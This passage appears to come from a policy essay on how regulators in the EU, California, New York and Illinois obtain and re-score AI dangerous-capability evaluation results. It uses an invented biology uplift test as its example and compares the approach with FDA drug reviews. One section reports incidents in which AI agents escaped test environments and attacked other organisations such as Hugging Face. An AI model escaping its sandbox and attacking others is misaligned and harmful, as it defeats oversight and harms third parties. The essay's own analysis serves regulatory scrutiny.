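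The company must also give the AI Office a model report that is much fuller than most published system cards. The report covers the relevant evaluations' results, scoring, elicitation and any human baselines. It must explain why the company considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make that explanation no longer hold. Reed and colleagues found nothing as concrete in any of the three public reports they graded in 2025.

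The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For the invented test, that could mean five of the 200 sets of instructions. A reader could learn from these what the task was like and perhaps how strictly the biologists marked, but couldn't re-score the result. Only 22 of the 200 sets are workable, so five random ones would include no workable set about 55% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with enough of them it could regrade the test. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove sensitive details.

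Outside evaluators must test the model too, unless the company can't find anyone qualified or shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, according to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The company can show this partly through similar benchmark scores. Those scores are weak evidence when a benchmark is saturated, because two models that both score 98% may differ a great deal on harder tasks. A company could then avoid outside testing of a model that is considerably more capable than the one it was compared with.

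### What the EU has enforced so far

Until August 2026, the EU could only request access to models. That May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. By then, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos without getting access, although the UK AI Security Institute had already tested the model (The Decoder, *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*).

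The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. In some of them, it asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment.

The AI Office then turned to incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations, most prominently the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. In November, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the office was still analysing the replies to its first requests and had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about these incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, even though companies must report them.

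It is disputed whether the Act covers those incidents. Some lawyers argue it applies only to models on the market. A Commission official told journalists that the EU won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The answer could also affect when the AI Office can demand capability results, because companies run most dangerous-capability evaluations before release.

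In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information". The planned cases concern escaped agents, so even if they end in fines, they may not show how the EU would treat a company whose capability threshold it considers too high.

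### California, New York and Illinois

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models to publish a framework describing their capability thresholds, their safeguards and how they use outside evaluators. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of these requirements, and neither law requires an audit. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two.

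Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the beginning of 2027, combines similar requirements with independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

Some other differences between California and New York matter to anyone looking for withheld results. California protects employees who disclose information about catastrophic risks, whereas New York removed its protections when it amended the RAISE Act in March 2026. Of the two states' regulators, only New York's can write further rules. New York has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help review companies' frameworks. The centre could reach its own verdict, but the RAISE Act doesn't oblige developers to act on it.

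California and New York define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition sets a minimum harm but no minimum probability. The epidemics that Righetti considered would kill far more than 50 people, but a reader can't tell from either law whether the rise in probability he estimated is material.

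The statutory definition also counts only harm from a "single incident". A model that helped with 1,000 ransomware attacks costing $4 million each would add $4 billion of damage without any one incident exceeding $1 billion. A threshold based on total harm per year, like the scientist's, can therefore be stricter than the statutory definition even when both use $1 billion.

The definition in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) helps with one disputed choice, which is what the control group should be allowed to use. It excludes risk from information that people can already get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose AI model. An answer that people could previously get only from older AI models still counts towards the risk. This supports giving the control group the internet but no AI models. A company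 that gave its control group last year's models would measure a smaller uplift than the one the definition seems to concern.

### Records that others could replicate

As amended, the RAISE Act no longer requires developers to keep records detailed enough for others to replicate a test. As introduced, the bill would have required a large developer to record its tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep those records for as long as it deployed the model plus five years (New York State Senate). The National Law Review lists the same duty in its account of the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025. The amendment of March 2026 repealed that text before it took effect.

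Developers must still publish summaries. A developer that redacts part of a document must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full version for five years, but it doesn't have to write a detailed record in the first place. For the invented test, "novices with the model did not perform significantly better" might well count as a summary of the result.

The dropped record-keeping duty would have helped regulators more than the public, because developers would have had to keep the records but not publish them. It also covered the material needed to repeat a test, which differs from the material needed to re-score one. A company could have described the task, time limit and marking scheme well enough for someone else to repeat the test, even if it hadn't kept each participant's marks. New York's regulator might still restore something similar, since it may consider additional reporting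 or publication requirements.

### Following a threshold and choosing the right one

The original RAISE Act also required a yearly independent audit and banned the release of any model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Cooley reports that the amendment removed both provisions. The audit would have checked whether a developer followed its own rules, whereas under the ban, a court could have decided that those rules were too lax.

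| | Compliance audit | Threshold review |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the invented test | Did the company apply its cut-off of 15 points and act on the result? | Is 15 points the right cut-off? |
| Evidence needed | The company's rule, the success counts and what the company did next | The success counts, estimates of harm, and a view on which error is worse |
| Answer for a rise of 12 points | It complied | It depends on the reviewer's tolerance for harm |
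| Where the law provides for it | Illinois | The EU, through the Commission's power to require safeguards |

New York requires large developers to follow their own frameworks but does not require an auditor. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, the first fine would be less than 0.2% of that revenue.

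Penalising companies for breaking their own frameworks can punish caution. Suppose three companies each measure a rise of 12 points and release their models with ordinary safeguards. The first had promised stronger safeguards at 10 points, the second at 15, and the third at "significant uplift". The first has broken its framework and risks a fine. The second has complied, and the attorney general would struggle to prove that the third has not. A company's lawyers could therefore reasonably advise it to set a high or vague threshold.

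The law offers some protection against this. A framework must describe the developer's thresholds "in detail", and a developer may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so readers would at least learn that a threshold had changed. But on a plain reading, the first company could raise its cut-off to 15 after seeing the result, release the model the same day, and publish the change and its justification a month later.

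*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that the law leaves outside assessment almost entirely to the developer, which only has to describe how it uses third parties. That criticism is fair, but requiring an audit would not by itself fix a lax threshold, because an auditor would find a company with a cut-off of 50 points fully compliant. An auditor has even less to check when a policy has no threshold. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR survey in which only 9 of 12 published safety policies contained capability thresholds.

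A compliance audit can still make re-scoring much more reliable if the auditor publishes the figures she checked. A statement such as "We confirm that 5 of 100 and 17 of 100 sets were workable" would let all readers apply their own cut-offs to verified figures, while "The company complied with its framework" would help only those who already accept the company's cut-off. Illinois could make its audits more useful by having auditors certify the evaluation results as well as the company's conduct.

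A threshold review is harder to do well because it depends on how much harm is tolerable, and someone must have the authority to decide that. A court defining "unreasonable risk" would have made that choice case by case, probably after hearing paid experts for both sides. The Commission will face the same difficulty the first time it tells a company that its threshold is too high. Outside experts could review the assumptions behind a test, as Barnett and Thiergart propose, without agreeing on how many deaths are tolerable, but their review wouldn't settle where the threshold should be.

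### How a legal pass mark changes behaviour

Governments could avoid these case-by-case judgements by writing a cut-off into law. If a rise of 15 points in a standard trial triggered stronger safeguards, companies would know what to prepare for. A regulator could act on a single published figure, and a company that added safeguards would know that its competitors had to add them at the same threshold. Under the EU's approach, a developer can't tell in advance which result would lead the Commission to intervene.

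Lawmakers already use thresholds like these to decide whom a law covers. The RAISE Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million. Companies can tell whether they are above a threshold, but they have a reason to stay just below it. The drafters evidently expected this, since the computing total includes later fine-tuning and the revenue includes affiliated companies, which prevents a developer from getting under either threshold by splitting up its training or its business.

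A legal line for capability would need similar protection, because test results are easier to influence than computing totals. A company could pass by chance alone. Suppose a model's true effect is a 20-point rise, from 5% to 25%, and the legal limit is 15 points. With 100 people in each group, about one trial in eight would show a rise below the limit. A company that ran three trials and reported only the lowest result would pass about a third of the time. The law would have to require every trial to be registered in advance and counted. It would also have to fix the elicitation, the marking scheme and the treatment of blanks, or companies could pass by choosing among defensible options.

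Reporting only whether a model passed also hides near misses. Suppose three successive models produce rises of 5, 12 and 14 points. If the company has to report only the verdict, the public learns just that all three were below the threshold. A ministry with a cut-off of 10 would have wanted to act on the second model, and anyone planning for the fourth would want to know that the third had come within a point of the threshold. The regulator can keep the clear trigger and preserve this information by making companies publish the figure and its uncertainty as well as the verdict.

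The line should also be only a minimum trigger for safeguards. A result above it can be reason enough to require them, but a result below it doesn't prove that a model is safe. If the law treated a pass as proof of safety, a company could cite it against any regulator that later wanted to intervene. Leaving regulators free to demand more avoids that problem, but it gives up some of the certainty that made a fixed line attractive.

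### The comparison with medicines

Medicines regulation is an example of routine re-scoring by a public authority. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the data on each patient in its main trials, in a standard format. The agency's statisticians rerun the company's analysis and try others, such as one that accounts differently for patients who dropped out. They often discuss the main outcome and the criterion for success with the company before the trial begins. The agency can refuse approval if it disagrees with the company's conclusion.

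For the invented test, this would put 200 rows of marks on a government computer. An official could count the blanks both ways, check the nine-step rule and see how much the borderline steps affect the result, all without the company's cooperation.

The FDA gets this data because nobody may sell a new drug without its approval. None of the AI laws described here requires approval before release, so a regulator has to ask for the evidence, often after the model is already in use. A drug trial measures the health of people similar to those who will take the drug, but a capability test measures success at a stand-in task, so even a flawless reanalysis provides weaker evidence about the harm that people care about. A model can also become more capable within months as people build better tools around it, while an approved drug keeps the same formula.

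The FDA's judgement about acceptable risk is also easier, because the patients who bear a drug's side effects are mostly those who hope to benefit from it. The victims of an engineered epidemic would include many people who never used the model. Finally, patient records are sensitive mainly for privacy reasons, whereas a model's good answer in a weapons test could help an attacker.

Because of these differences, an AI regulator would be less sure than the FDA of what a recalculated result means, and would need tighter security for the answers behind it. None of them is a reason to withhold the rows of marks from a regulator.

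### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Two AI companies also voluntarily promised outside scrutiny in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

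Embedded evaluators are more likely than auditors of internal controls to see raw results. Someone who works inside a company could watch the tests as they run, learn about trials that the company later left out, and read the transcripts before anyone summarises them, though this depends on what each company lets its evaluators see. An auditor of internal controls mainly checks whether a company follows its own procedures. She may need raw results to do that, but she has no mandate to decide that the company's threshold is wrong.

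Neither promise appears to give anyone else a right to the results. The scientist at the health ministry would benefit only if the evaluators' or auditors' agreements let them publish success counts and publicly disagree with the company.
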